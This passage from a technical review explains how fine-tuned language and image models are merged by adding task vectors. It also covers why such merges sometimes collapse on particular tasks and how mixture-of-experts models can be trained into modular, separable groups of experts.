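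Two other findings suggest that the base model matters. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that adding two task vectors produces internal features close to the sum of the features in the two separate models. *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports that the base model's existing knowledge of a subject was the strongest predictor of whether a fine-tuned update would merge well. This is a correlation, but it fits the Taylor expansion if fine-tuning requires smaller weight changes when the base model already has some knowledge of the subject.

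### Low-loss paths between models

Researchers often picture a network's loss, a measure of its error, as the height of a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights. Training moves a model downhill. The average of two models is halfway along the straight line between them, so averaging works badly if that line crosses a ridge.

The loss barrier between two models is the highest loss along the straight line between their weights, minus the average loss at the line's two ends. If it is about zero, the models are linearly mode connected. Crisostomi describes how Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. Copies that shared a short early part of their training before separating usually ended up with no barrier between them. Models fine-tuned from one base are usually connected for the same reason, since they share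 all of its pre-training.

Porrello, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025), in *A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning*, worked out what averaging does to the loss when the landscape is approximately quadratic. For two models with equal weight, their result is

loss of the average model = average of the two losses − ⅛(τ₁ − τ₂)ᵀH(τ₁ − τ₂)

where H is now the Hessian of the loss, and the loss covers both tasks. If the landscape is bowl-shaped, the last term cannot be negative, so the average model is at least as good as the two models are on average.

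This guarantee is weak when a specialist does very badly on the other task, because the average of the two losses is then high. Porrello and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning in a way that preserves the base model's behaviour outside the new task. To ensure that the loss is bowl-shaped, they also assume that the base model is already at a minimum of the combined loss. Under a quadratic approximation, no merged model could then have a lower combined loss than the base model. The result therefore explains why averaging is safe better than it explains why averaging brings an improvement.

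### Models from different random starts

If two networks start from different random weights, averaging them usually fails even when they have learned the same task equally well, mainly because their neurons are in different orders.

Suppose network A computes the absolute value of a number x with two hidden neurons, each of which turns negative totals into zero. The first neuron receives x, the second receives −x, and the output is their sum. Network B is identical except that its neurons are swapped, so it also computes the absolute value. The input weights are 1 and −1 in A and −1 and 1 in B. Averaging them gives 0 for both neurons, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

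The neurons in a layer of 256 can be put in 256 factorial orders, a number with 507 digits, and the network computes the same function in any of them if the next layer's weights are rearranged to match. Two networks trained from different random starts are very unlikely to end up with the same order. Fine-tuning from a shared base avoids this mismatch because pre-training has fixed the role of each neuron, and fine-tuning seldom changes it much.

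Alignment methods reorder one network's neurons to match another's before averaging the two. Crisostomi explains the best-known one, Git Re-Basin, which has several ways to pair neurons. One pairs neurons that respond alike when both networks run on the same data. Another pairs neurons with similar weights, which requires no data. Finding the best pairing by weights across all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves the pairing one layer at a time. It then reorders the second network's neurons, which does not change that network's outputs, and averages the two networks. Rahim Entezari and colleagues have conjectured that most trained solutions would have no barrier between them after the right reordering.

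Reordering neurons is often not enough to align two transformers. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream doesn't change the model's output if the layers' weights are adjusted to compensate, so two transformers may represent the same information along different axes. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned these rotations as well as the neurons and the attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a text or image. They found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained image transformers, and between independently trained GPT-2 models.

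An alternative is to prevent the problem. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes networks in which the designer fixes some of each neuron's weights in advance, so the neurons are not interchangeable. Independently trained networks of this kind can be linearly connected without alignment.

These experiments mostly concern models trained on the same task. They show that two solutions to one problem can be made compatible, but they don't show that two separately learned skills will work when added together.

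### How long to fine-tune

A better specialist does not necessarily make a better ingredient for a merged model. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, explain why, and Crisostomi's thesis develops the same account. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the negative gradient. If a team takes a single step of size η using its whole dataset, its task vector is

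τ₁ = −η∇L₁(θ₀)

where L₁ is the loss on its task. Adding a second team's vector gives −η(∇L₁ + ∇L₂), which is exactly the step that a model would take if it trained on both datasets together. Scaling the sum by λ only changes the size of the step.

The two procedures differ from the second step onwards, because each team calculates its gradient at the point its own training has reached, whereas joint training calculates both gradients at one shared point. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting gap is of order η² and depends on the curvature of the losses and on how much the tasks' gradients differ.

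A model with a single weight θ can show the effect. Suppose the first task's loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and the second's is 1.5(θ + 1)², which is lowest at θ = −1 and has three times the weight. We train one model on each task, starting from θ = 0 and taking steps of size 0.1, and then average the two models.

| Steps taken | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average of the two | Joint training | Combined loss of the average |
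|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.51 | −0.16 | −0.18 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.41 | −0.83 | −0.21 | −0.34 | 1.67 |
| Fully trained | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.50 | 2.00 |

The average of the two models matches joint training exactly after one step and performs best after five. If both models train until they are perfect at their own tasks, their average falls back to 0, losing all the benefit of training.

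The theorem applies less directly to real fine-tuning. It assumes that each epoch, or pass through the data, is a single step, but an epoch usually contains many steps based on small batches of data, and engineers use more complicated update rules. The evidence that the idea also holds in practice is empirical. In Crisostomi's image-classification experiments, the total gradient after ten epochs pointed in much the same direction as the first epoch's, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 on every task (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Merging models after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

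Horoi and colleagues measured the effect of training length more closely by fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on the eight image tasks for up to 2,048 steps. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the specialists' accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, but the accuracy of the model made by adding their task vectors fell from 72.7% to 69.8%. With LoRA, the combined model's accuracy fell from 67.0% at 128 steps to 61.1% at 2,048. The language model T5 showed the same pattern.

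The researchers trace the decline to unusual or mislabelled examples. After the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss, so late training consisted largely of memorising them. The changes needed for this were specific to each task and conflicted more when the researchers added the vectors. Merging then destroyed much of what had been memorised. Of the examples that the specialists classified correctly and the merged model did not, more than half were among the hardest 30%. But removing the hardest examples from the training data made the merged models worse, so at least some of the memorised material was useful. Stopping training early worked better. For T5, it raised the merged model's accuracy from 70.1% at 2,048 steps to 75.0%.

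The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has a similar optimum. In *CABS+* (2026), the merged model's accuracy peaked at 81.3% with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and declined at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The share of weights that the task vectors had in common kept falling as the learning rate rose, so less overlap did not guarantee a better merge.

Newer results show that the advice to stop early depends on the merging method. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) used a form of LoRA to fine-tune small Qwen 3.5 language models as specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. They trained each specialist for between a quarter and five times the number of steps that was best for its task. Simple averaging worked best with undertrained specialists and lost 14 to 23 percentage points by the longest training time.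 TIES, a method that discards small changes and resolves conflicts where specialists change a weight in opposite directions, worked best with specialists trained well past their own optimum.

This contradicts Horoi and colleagues, who found that long training hurt TIES as well. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger models and larger LoRA matrices explain the difference, but they tested only one model family and one training recipe. They also found that the loss barrier between specialists grew with training but stayed moderate even after the longest training. The specialists were still in the same valley of the loss landscape, so longer training probably hurt simple averaging because their task vectors conflicted.

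## Why does adding fine-tuned models sometimes fail?

Models fine-tuned from the same base usually stay in the same valley of the loss landscape, but a model made by adding them can still lose most of what one of them learned. The damage is often uneven, so the merged model may do some tasks almost as well as the models fine-tuned for them and fail badly at others.

### Merging collapse

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, examined how common these failures are. They fine-tuned each of eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families separately on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of short language tests, producing 64 specialists. They then merged the eight specialists from each base model using simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, SLERP and DARE. SLERP averages along an arc instead of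 a straight line, and DARE deletes a random share of the weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

The merging loss is the percentage of a specialist's score that the merged model loses on that specialist's task. Averaged over the eight tasks, this loss was 13% to 34% across the base models for every method except DARE, for which it was 21% to 66%. The table gives the accuracy on each task for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Task arithmetic and SLERP were within three percentage points of simple averaging on every task.

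| Task | Specialist | Averaging | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is this sentence grammatical? | 86.1% | 82.5% | 62.2% | 0.0% |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 90.8% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 27.0% |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 88.0% | 74.0% | 55.4% | 31.6% |
| QNLI: does this sentence answer the question? | 95.3% | 88.3% | 64.4% | 50.5% |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 88.0% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
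| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 89.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 47.7% |
| SST-2: is this film review positive? | 96.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| WNLI: what does this pronoun refer to? | 78.9% | 19.7% | 16.9% | 43.7% |

Averaging lowered scores by less than two points on RTE and SST-2, but by 25 points on QQP and 59 on WNLI. Larger models did no better. Averaging's merging loss on WNLI was 48% for the 3B version of Qwen2.5, 75% for the 7B and 85% for the 14B.

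Some of these scores don't seem to reflect lost ability. All five methods scored exactly 63.2% on QQP, which suggests that the merged models gave the same answer to every pair of questions. WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and a model that scores 20% must be reversing many answers or giving invalid ones. DARE seems to have had the same problem on two other tasks with two possible answers, where it scored zero.

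Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the task and hardly at all on the merging method. The differences between tasks were highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), while those between methods were not significant (p = 0.58). But their test of the methods treated variation between tasks as noise, which makes a real difference between methods hard to detect. DARE was clearly worse than the others, and TIES did much worse than averaging on CoLA, MRPC and QNLI. The results do support the narrower claim that no method prevented collapse on the worst-affected tasks.

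The same pattern appeared in models that other people had fine-tuned. The team took LoRA updates, or adapters, from a public collection based on Mistral-7B, formed 25 random groups of eight, and merged each group by averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group kept every task within 10%. A single task could cause most of the loss. In one group merged with TIES, replacing one task with a more compatible one cut the worst loss from 70.8% to below 20%.

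### Hidden states and a proposed limit

To learn what predicts a collapse, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists. They tried four measures of conflict between two task vectors, based on the sizes of the changes, their signs and the angle between the vectors. None had a statistically significant correlation with the merging loss under any method.

A measure based on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer produces for a given input, did better. The researchers ran all the specialists on the same inputs, five from each task, and measured how far apart their last-layer hidden states were. Pairs that were further apart lost more when merged, with p-values of 0.006 or less for every merging method except DARE.

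They extended this to groups of eight with a difficulty score, which is 1 divided by a specialist's average similarity to the others. WNLI scored 4.9 and QQP scored 2.5, while the other six GLUE tasks scored between 1.5 and 1.8. The score correlated with the loss in all four groups tested, but each correlation rests on eight points and depends heavily on one or two extreme tasks. In one group, a task that scored 1.9 lost at least 40% under every method, while one that scored 2.2 gained slightly from averaging.

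The team also offers a theorem to explain why distance between hidden states should matter. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two specialists' hidden states, averaged over inputs as a root mean square. The distortion of a merged model is its mean squared distance from the specialist that it matches least well. The paper's introduction presents

Δ² · d / (2(d + 1))

as a floor that no merge by weighted averaging can get below, where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. The theorem itself says that *some* weighted average has a distortion no larger than this. The formula is therefore a ceiling on the smallest achievable distortion, and the floor that the theorem proves is Δ²/4.

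The midpoint between two specialists a distance Δ apart is Δ/2 from each, so its squared distance from each is Δ²/4. If three specialists sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides Δ, the best point is the centre, and its squared distance from each corner is Δ²/3, the formula's value for d = 2. Jung's theorem (1901) shows that this arrangement and its higher-dimensional equivalents are the worst cases. Eight specialists span at most seven dimensions, however long the hidden state is, so their smallest achievable distortion is between 0.25Δ² and 0.44Δ².

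The ceiling also holds only if averaging the models' weights averages their hidden states. Cao and colleagues derive this from linear mode connectivity, but the loss can stay low along the line between two models even if the hidden states do not change linearly. They also assume that every weighted average of the specialists has a low training loss, which is false in a collapse.

The lower bound of Δ²/4 holds without either assumption, because no point can be close to two points that are far apart. But it applies to every network, including one trained on all eight tasks together that does them all well. Distortion includes the distance from the WNLI specialist on film reviews, and a merged model can be good without matching that specialist there. The theorem therefore does not prove that distant specialists must merge badly, and the evidence for the hidden-state measure is the correlations.

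### Interference that depends on the prompt

Accuracy changes only when a model's final answer changes. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, used a finer measure based on the probabilities of the next word. Before a language model calculates these probabilities, it gives every possible word a raw score called a logit. If two adapters A and B do not interact, the merged model's logits should be

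logits(A) + logits(B) − logits(base)

For a model with only two possible words, this additive prediction is the same as adding log-odds.

The researchers then calculated an interaction ratio, dividing the merged model's distance from the additive prediction by its distance from the base model, with both distances measured between output probabilities. A ratio of zero means that the adapters are exactly additive on this scale. The researchers averaged both distances over 60 prompts of each kind and 36 combinations of scaling factors. They also gave all the task vectors the same length so that larger updates would not look worse just because of their size.

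In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference between merges depended on the prompts. On coding prompts, the ratio was 8.5% for a merge of code and safety adapters and 2.5% for a merge of code and mathematics adapters, a difference of 6.0 percentage points. On mathematics prompts, the ratios were 3.0% and 2.9%, a difference of 0.1 points. The difference on coding prompts also appeared in a 7B Qwen model, at 9.5 points, and in Llama-3.1-8B, at 4.9 points. The same two task vectors can therefore interact much more strongly on one kind of input than on another, and a single figure for their interference leaves out this important variation.

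A merge with a high ratio can be harmless. Two adapters trained on the same coding data with different random seeds had a ratio of 9.3%, higher than that of the code and safety pair. Their purposes don't conflict, but adding them pushes the model about twice as far in a similar direction, where the network's response is no longer linear. A random vector of the same length was almost perfectly additive with the code adapters.

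The format of the prompt mattered as much as its subject. Zhu and colleagues gave the models 60 public coding prompts as plain text and found a contrast of 6.9 points. The contrast fell to 0.3 points when they put the same prompts in the instruction template used to train the adapters, a fixed wording that introduces the task and marks where the response begins. In a chat template absent from the adapters' training, the contrast was 12.5 points, though the 95% interval was wide (7.7 to 20.9).

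Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, traced the fall in the ratio to its denominator. Each adapter had learned to respond to the training template, so with that template the models' predictions were about 13 times as far from the base model's as they were without it. The numerator, the distance from the additive prediction, did not shrink.

A merged model can do well on a benchmark even though its adapters still interfere with each other. Benchmark questions usually come in an instruction template. If that template matches the one used in training, the adapters' main effects dominate the output, and an interaction of the same absolute size is less likely to change the model's answer than it would be without the template. A user who pastes in code without the template may therefore get a different result. Scoring answers as right or wrong makes the interaction even harder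 to detect. When Zhu and colleagues ran the programs that the models wrote, the contrast was 4.1 points on one benchmark, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and close to zero on another. Those results are consistent with either no interference or a moderate amount.

The main measure covers only the first word or word fragment of the response, so it does not show how much harm the hidden interaction does. The training template also stops hiding the interaction when a merge includes more tasks. In Zhu's experiments, the ratio under the template rose from 0.3% with two adapters to 20% with four and 82% with six.

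### Failure without interaction

Zhu found a case of merging collapse that interaction between the adapters did not cause. Adding six adapters to Qwen2.5-1.5B with a scaling factor of 1.5 reduced the score on coding prompts from about 91%, with the code adapter alone, to 42%. Zhu then removed the interaction while the model was running. At every position in the text, Zhu replaced the merged model's hidden state at a given layer with the base model's hidden state plus the six changes that the adapters would have made separately. This made the adapters' effects additive at that layer, but the model still scored only 25% to 39%.

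The six updates would therefore have broken the model even if their effects had added perfectly. The car and truck example in the previous section failed in the same way, because one task's update had an unwanted effect on another task. Reducing the unwanted effects works in such cases. In one run with three adapters on a 7B model, lowering the scaling factor from 2 to 1 cut the average loss on coding from 30% to about 10%.

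These experiments show that a remedy can make a merge more additive without making the merged model work. But they used small models, three random seeds and unusually large scaling factors, so they do not rule out that interaction is sometimes harmful. Removing a quarter of the interaction raised the coding score in all three runs, although it made the model worse at predicting the specialists' own answers.

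### Remedies that edit the task vectors

TIES deals with weights that fine-tuning on different tasks changes in opposite directions. It first trims each task vector by keeping only its largest changes. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining changes, discards those whose sign differs from the total's, and averages the rest. Suppose three task vectors change a weight by +0.04, +0.03 and −0.05. The total is positive, so TIES discards the −0.05 and averages the other two to get +0.035. Plain averaging would give +0.007, because the changes mostly cancel. TIES stays close to the first two tasks' changes, but it replaces the third task's change with one in the wrong direction.

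In Zhu's six-adapter collapse, TIES raised the coding score from 42% to 84%. Trimming alone raised it to 73%, so most of the improvement did not need the sign rule. Both procedures make the combined update smaller, which may be why they helped. Cao and colleagues' table shows that discarding changes can also hurt performance. TIES preserved RTE slightly better than averaging did, but was 20 points worse on CoLA.

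DARE reduces conflicts between tasks by deleting changes at random, so that fewer weights receive changes from several tasks at once. If it deletes 90% of the changes, it multiplies the rest by ten to keep the expected change to each weight the same. Each remaining change is then ten times too large, and the whole update vector becomes about three times as long. This works if fine-tuning has spread redundant information over many weights and the errors average out. Otherwise, the result can be very poor, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments and in the collapse Zhu reported, where DARE scored only 18%.

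Subspace methods look for conflicts between directions rather than between individual weights. Singular value decomposition splits a weight update, which is a matrix, into directions ordered by strength. Some methods then separate the strong directions that different tasks share, while others even out the strengths so that a few directions do not dominate. These methods work well on image classifiers. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) reports one comparison on six image tasks, in which the subspace method Iso-C averaged 88.8% accuracy and TIES averaged 77.1%.

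It is less clear that overlapping directions are the underlying problem. *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that overlap between ordinary adapters grows with their rank (the maximum number of directions each can use), but barely grows when the adapters are trained to be orthogonal. Orthogonal updates can still interact, however, as the previous section showed. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) even found that pairs of image models merged better when the input directions most affected by their updates overlapped more. Overlap may therefore be a sign of compatible solutions as well as of competition for the same space.

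The advantage of these more elaborate methods also seems to disappear on collections of ordinary public models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) merged random subsets of 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Of the six merging methods tested, only plain task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and every model in the merge, usually by less than one percentage point. TIES stayed close to the base model, which is unsurprising because its settings kept only the largest 10% of changes and multiplied the result by 0.1.

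Hitit and colleagues merged models with overlapping purposes. Unlike in most merging studies, their goal was a model that was better on average, not one that preserved eight distinct skills. Methods designed to protect separate skills have less to protect in that setting.

### Recalculating the effect at the fine-tuned model

The remedies above change the task vectors by general rules, without calculating how one task's vector will affect another task's specialist. A first-order approximation can estimate this effect, but the estimate depends on whether it is calculated at the weights of the base model or those of the specialist. In the two-weight network from the previous section, whose output is u·v, raising v by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output of the base model, where u = 1. The same change adds 0.3 in a specialist where training has raised u to 3. An estimate made at the base model is therefore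 only a third of the true effect on the specialist, which a calculation at the specialist's own weights gives exactly.

Hidekel and Raviv found that the accuracy of a first-order forecast depends heavily on where it is calculated. They took a CLIP model fine-tuned on one image task (the specialist), added another task's vector at a fifth of its full strength, and compared the forecast change in the outputs with the actual change. The cosine similarity was 0.95 when they calculated the forecast at the specialist and 0.12 when they calculated it at the base model. Moving back along the specialist's own task vector spoiled the forecast, but moving equally far in a random direction left it almost as accurate, so the distance between the two models was not the reason. Most of the change happened in the first 50 steps of fine-tuning, when the weights had moved only a fifth of their final distance.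 These results help explain why a first-order approximation at the base model performed so poorly in Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments.

Their method, LR-Merge, uses these forecasts to improve an existing merge. It calculates how slightly increasing or decreasing each task vector in each block of layers would change the merged model's outputs on a few unlabelled examples. It then chooses the amounts that bring those outputs closest to the specialists' answers, and repeats the calculation once at the new position. On the standard eight image tasks, this raised the accuracy of Iso-CTS, a relative of Iso-C, from 84.2% to 86.1%. On twenty tasks, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.3%, though with only one set of models. On six tasks, LR-Merge improved a different starting merge by 3.1 points, but the same procedure with forecasts from the base model made that merge 3.8 points worse.

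The method only adjusts how much of each task vector the merged model receives, so it cannot remove a harmful effect that is tied to a useful one. It also needs the specialists and some examples from every task, and its forecasts become less accurate as the model moves further from its starting point. For complete merges by task arithmetic, the cosine similarity fell to 0.72, although a second calculation at the midpoint of the path restored it to 0.98. LR-Merge did not improve a merge that was already close to its specialists. Hidekel and Raviv's language-model experiments are only pilot studies.

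### Predicting which merges will work

Researchers disagree about whether it is possible to predict from the weights if two models will merge well. Cao and colleagues found no useful signal in sizes, signs or angles. Zhu and colleagues could not predict interference in new pairs of tasks from summaries of the weights. In Hidekel and Raviv's experiments, the angle between two task vectors correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy (0.12), while their forecast had a correlation of 0.75.

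Other negative results are weaker than they look. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) found that the angles between adapters poorly predicted how well they combined, and that a merging rule based on those angles did no better than averaging. But the merged models answered only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the benchmark questions correctly, which is too low to show much difference between merges. Cao and colleagues had only 28 pairs, all made from the same eight specialists. With so few pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a modest one.

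The most systematic positive result comes from Zhou and colleagues, who merged all 190 pairs of 20 image classifiers with five methods. They calculated 28 measures for each pair and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict the merged model's accuracy relative to the specialists. On pairs that included a task left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 across the methods and two model sizes. The measures therefore accounted for between a fifth and half of the variation.

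Most of that predictive power came from measures that need data as well as the weights. The most consistent signal was the distance between the two specialists' gradients, which describe how each one's loss would respond to further changes in its weights and require a few examples to calculate. Leaving out all the gradient measures reduced the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, while leaving out the measures of length and angle between task vectors reduced it by only about 0.01. Because simple geometry predicts so little, the results are closer to those of the negative studies than the headline correlations suggest.

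Zhou and colleagues also dispute the view in *Will it Merge?* that mergeability is a property of an individual model. They found one set of best predictors for task arithmetic and TIES and another for the other three methods, and conclude that mergeability depends on the method and the partner. This evidence is indirect, because many of the 28 measures overlap, so two different weighted sums could rank the pairs in much the same order. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that both views are partly right. The WNLI specialist's hidden states were far from those of all seven others, so it would probably be a poor partner for any of them, but the other seven could merge well without it.

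The simplest way to find out how a single merge will perform is to build the merged model and test it, since adding weights takes little compute. Forecasts are more useful when there are many candidates. Hidekel and Raviv used one set of calculations to rank all 57 possible combinations of two or more tasks out of six, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the merged models' actual accuracy.

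### Using two skills in one task

Most of these experiments test each skill separately, but a merged model that passes a mathematics test and a Swahili test may still fail at mathematics problems written in Swahili. Weight disentanglement does not rule out this failure, because its definition covers only inputs that belong to one task or to neither, not inputs that need both.

The closest evidence comes from work on languages. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a technique called the chat vector, in which researchers subtract an English base model from its chat version and add the difference to a model further pre-trained in another language. The resulting model can follow instructions in the new language without further training. Both parts are needed, because the added difference provides the ability to hold a conversation and the further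 pre-training provides knowledge of the language. Song and Zheng also report that interpolating between a model specialised in English and one specialised in another language can improve performance in languages with little training data.

These successes may be unusually easy cases, because a language mostly determines the words and a style of response mostly determines what the model does with them. Some skills conflict by definition. Song and Zheng give the example of merging a model trained to write concise summaries with one trained to elaborate in detail, which often produces a model that is worse at both. If the user doesn't specify in the prompt which kind of answer they want, no setting of the weights can provide both.

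A stricter test would compare the base model, the two specialists and the merged model on problems that need both skills. Suppose they solve 5%, 10%, 10% and 50% of the problems, respectively. The interaction is then 50 − 10 − 10 + 5, or 35 percentage points. A merge that combines skills successfully would therefore be strongly super-additive on this test, even if neither part affected performance on the other's separate task.

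## Does composition work better when the parts are trained to be combined?

Engineers who merge fine-tuned models usually have to use existing ones, but if they plan the combination in advance, they can train the parts for it. Most such attempts use a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert keeps its own weights, so engineers can put several in one model without averaging their weights.

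### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feedforward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has n of these networks side by side, E₁ to Eₙ. The router multiplies the token's hidden state x by a table of weights to get a score rᵢ for each expert, then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

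pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + … + exp(rₙ)]

It keeps the k experts with the largest p, and the layer outputs their weighted sum:

y = sum over the k chosen experts of pᵢEᵢ(x)

Many models rescale the chosen weights so that they sum to 1, and some add a shared expert that processes every token. The layer then adds y to the token's hidden state. Running only the chosen experts saves computation, because a model with 128 experts and k = 8 runs eight of them for each token, though it has to keep all 128 in memory.

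If the choice of experts and their weights are fixed, the experts' contributions add up to the output. This no longer holds once a change affects the routing. Suppose k = 2, the router scores four experts in the ratio 9 : 6 : 4 : 2, and the experts output 10, 5, 10 and 1. After rescaling, the first two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the layer outputs 8, of which the first expert supplies 6. Removing that expert lowers the output by only 1, because the third expert takes its place. Removing the third expert alone changes nothing, since it was not among the top two. Removing both lowers the output by 4, because each can substitute for the other.

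The layers also interact, because a change in one layer alters the hidden state that the next layer receives and so can change which experts the next router chooses.

### What the experts specialise in

Ordinary training rarely produces a mixture-of-experts model in which each expert handles one subject, such as medicine or law. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted all the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert in a single subject would have all its features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller model. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts have some coherence, but each handles a collection of mostly unrelated things.

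Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that subjects that seldom occur together can share an expert without interfering much, just as unrelated features can share a neuron. The second is load balancing. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest untrained, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. A small batch of text may cover only a few subjects, and if developers calculate the penalty over such a batch, the router can use every expert evenly only by spreading each subject across many of them.

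*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) likewise concludes that we should not expect routing to follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

### Teaching experts to work in groups

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) designed such an objective in *EMO*. They trained two models on a trillion tokens, each with 14 billion weights, 128 experts per layer and eight experts active for each token. One was a standard mixture of experts. In the other, EMO, each document had its own pool of experts. The router averaged each expert's p over the document's tokens and kept the d experts with the highest averages, and every token had to choose from that pool. A document usually stays on one subject, so experts that share a pool learn to handle a subject together without subject labels.

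The pool size, d, varied randomly between documents. In a trial with d fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when it used 32 experts, but only 33.6% when it used all 128. With random pool sizes, it scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128. The team also had to change the load balancing, because the usual penalty pushes each document's tokens towards many experts, while the pool restricts them to a few. They measured expert use over a much larger set of documents, so that different documents could use different experts while each kept to its own pool.

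To test whether the groups could work alone, the researchers kept the experts that the router used most on examples from one subject and deleted the rest. With 25% of the experts left, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points and EMO lost about 1. With 12.5% left, the standard model lost about 15 points and EMO about 3. The complete standard model scored 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, so a loss of 15 points would erase most of its 17.4-point lead over guessing. On one arithmetic problem, the standard model produced a string of repeated numbers when cut to eight experts per layer, while EMO, cut to the same number, worked out the right answer.

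Modularity did reduce performance slightly. The complete EMO scored 12.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 13.9% for the standard model. It was also behind by 1.8 points on a group of question-answering tasks and by 0.8 points on both MMLU-Pro and a group of multiple-choice tests, but ahead by 0.4 points on MMLU. The deficit is probably real, because EMO was behind on the same four measures in a shorter training run, although Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matching.

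The averages also leave out the exam category "other", which mixes unrelated subjects. In that category, small groups of EMO's experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. This is expected of a modular system, since a mixture of subjects needs more of its modules.

A developer may not have to train a model this way from the start. The team took the standard model and introduced document pools only for a final 50 billion tokens, about 5% of its training. With only a quarter of its experts, this version lost 3.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for the original EMO. With an eighth, it lost 6.9 points, compared with 2.9.

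Larger models trained in the ordinary way seem to lose much less from such cuts than Wang and colleagues' standard model did. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and the models' performance on code generation fell by at most 2%. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, removed three quarters of the experts from Qwen3-235B, and the model kept 97% of its score on a mathematics benchmark. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) reports that, in DeepSeek-R1, five examples are enough to identify over 90% of the experts that matter most for a subject.

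These results rule out the general claim that standard mixtures of experts break when reduced to a subset. The selection method may explain part of the difference. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues chose experts jointly, because an expert is worth less if a similar one stays, and then adjusted the remaining weights to reproduce the original layer's output. Better selection is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because Wang and colleagues also tried an advanced selection method on their standard model, which still deteriorated sharply. The very large models may also have more experts to spare. If a model can still do mathematics without most of its experts, it didn't need them for mathematics, but they may do other jobs or be redundant.

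### Training experts apart, beside a common anchor

EMO trains all its experts together. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* to let organisations contribute experts to a shared model without sharing their data. A hospital, for example, may hold useful text that it cannot legally share. The researchers simulated this with seven separate datasets, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts.

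Every data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights, and builds a mixture with two experts per layer, both copied from that model's feedforward network. One copy, the anchor, stays frozen, and so do the attention layers. Training changes only the other copy and its part of the router, so the new expert learns to work alongside the anchor, with attention layers that deliver information in a fixed format. Since every owner uses the same anchor and attention layers, experts trained separately should work together.

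The router must also be trained in parts that can be combined. Its table has one row of weights per expert, so each owner can train one row, and joining the experts means stacking the rows. But each owner's training compares the new expert only with the anchor, not with other owners' experts. To compensate, the researchers subtract a constant from each new expert's score, so the router chooses that expert only when its original score beats the anchor's by a margin.

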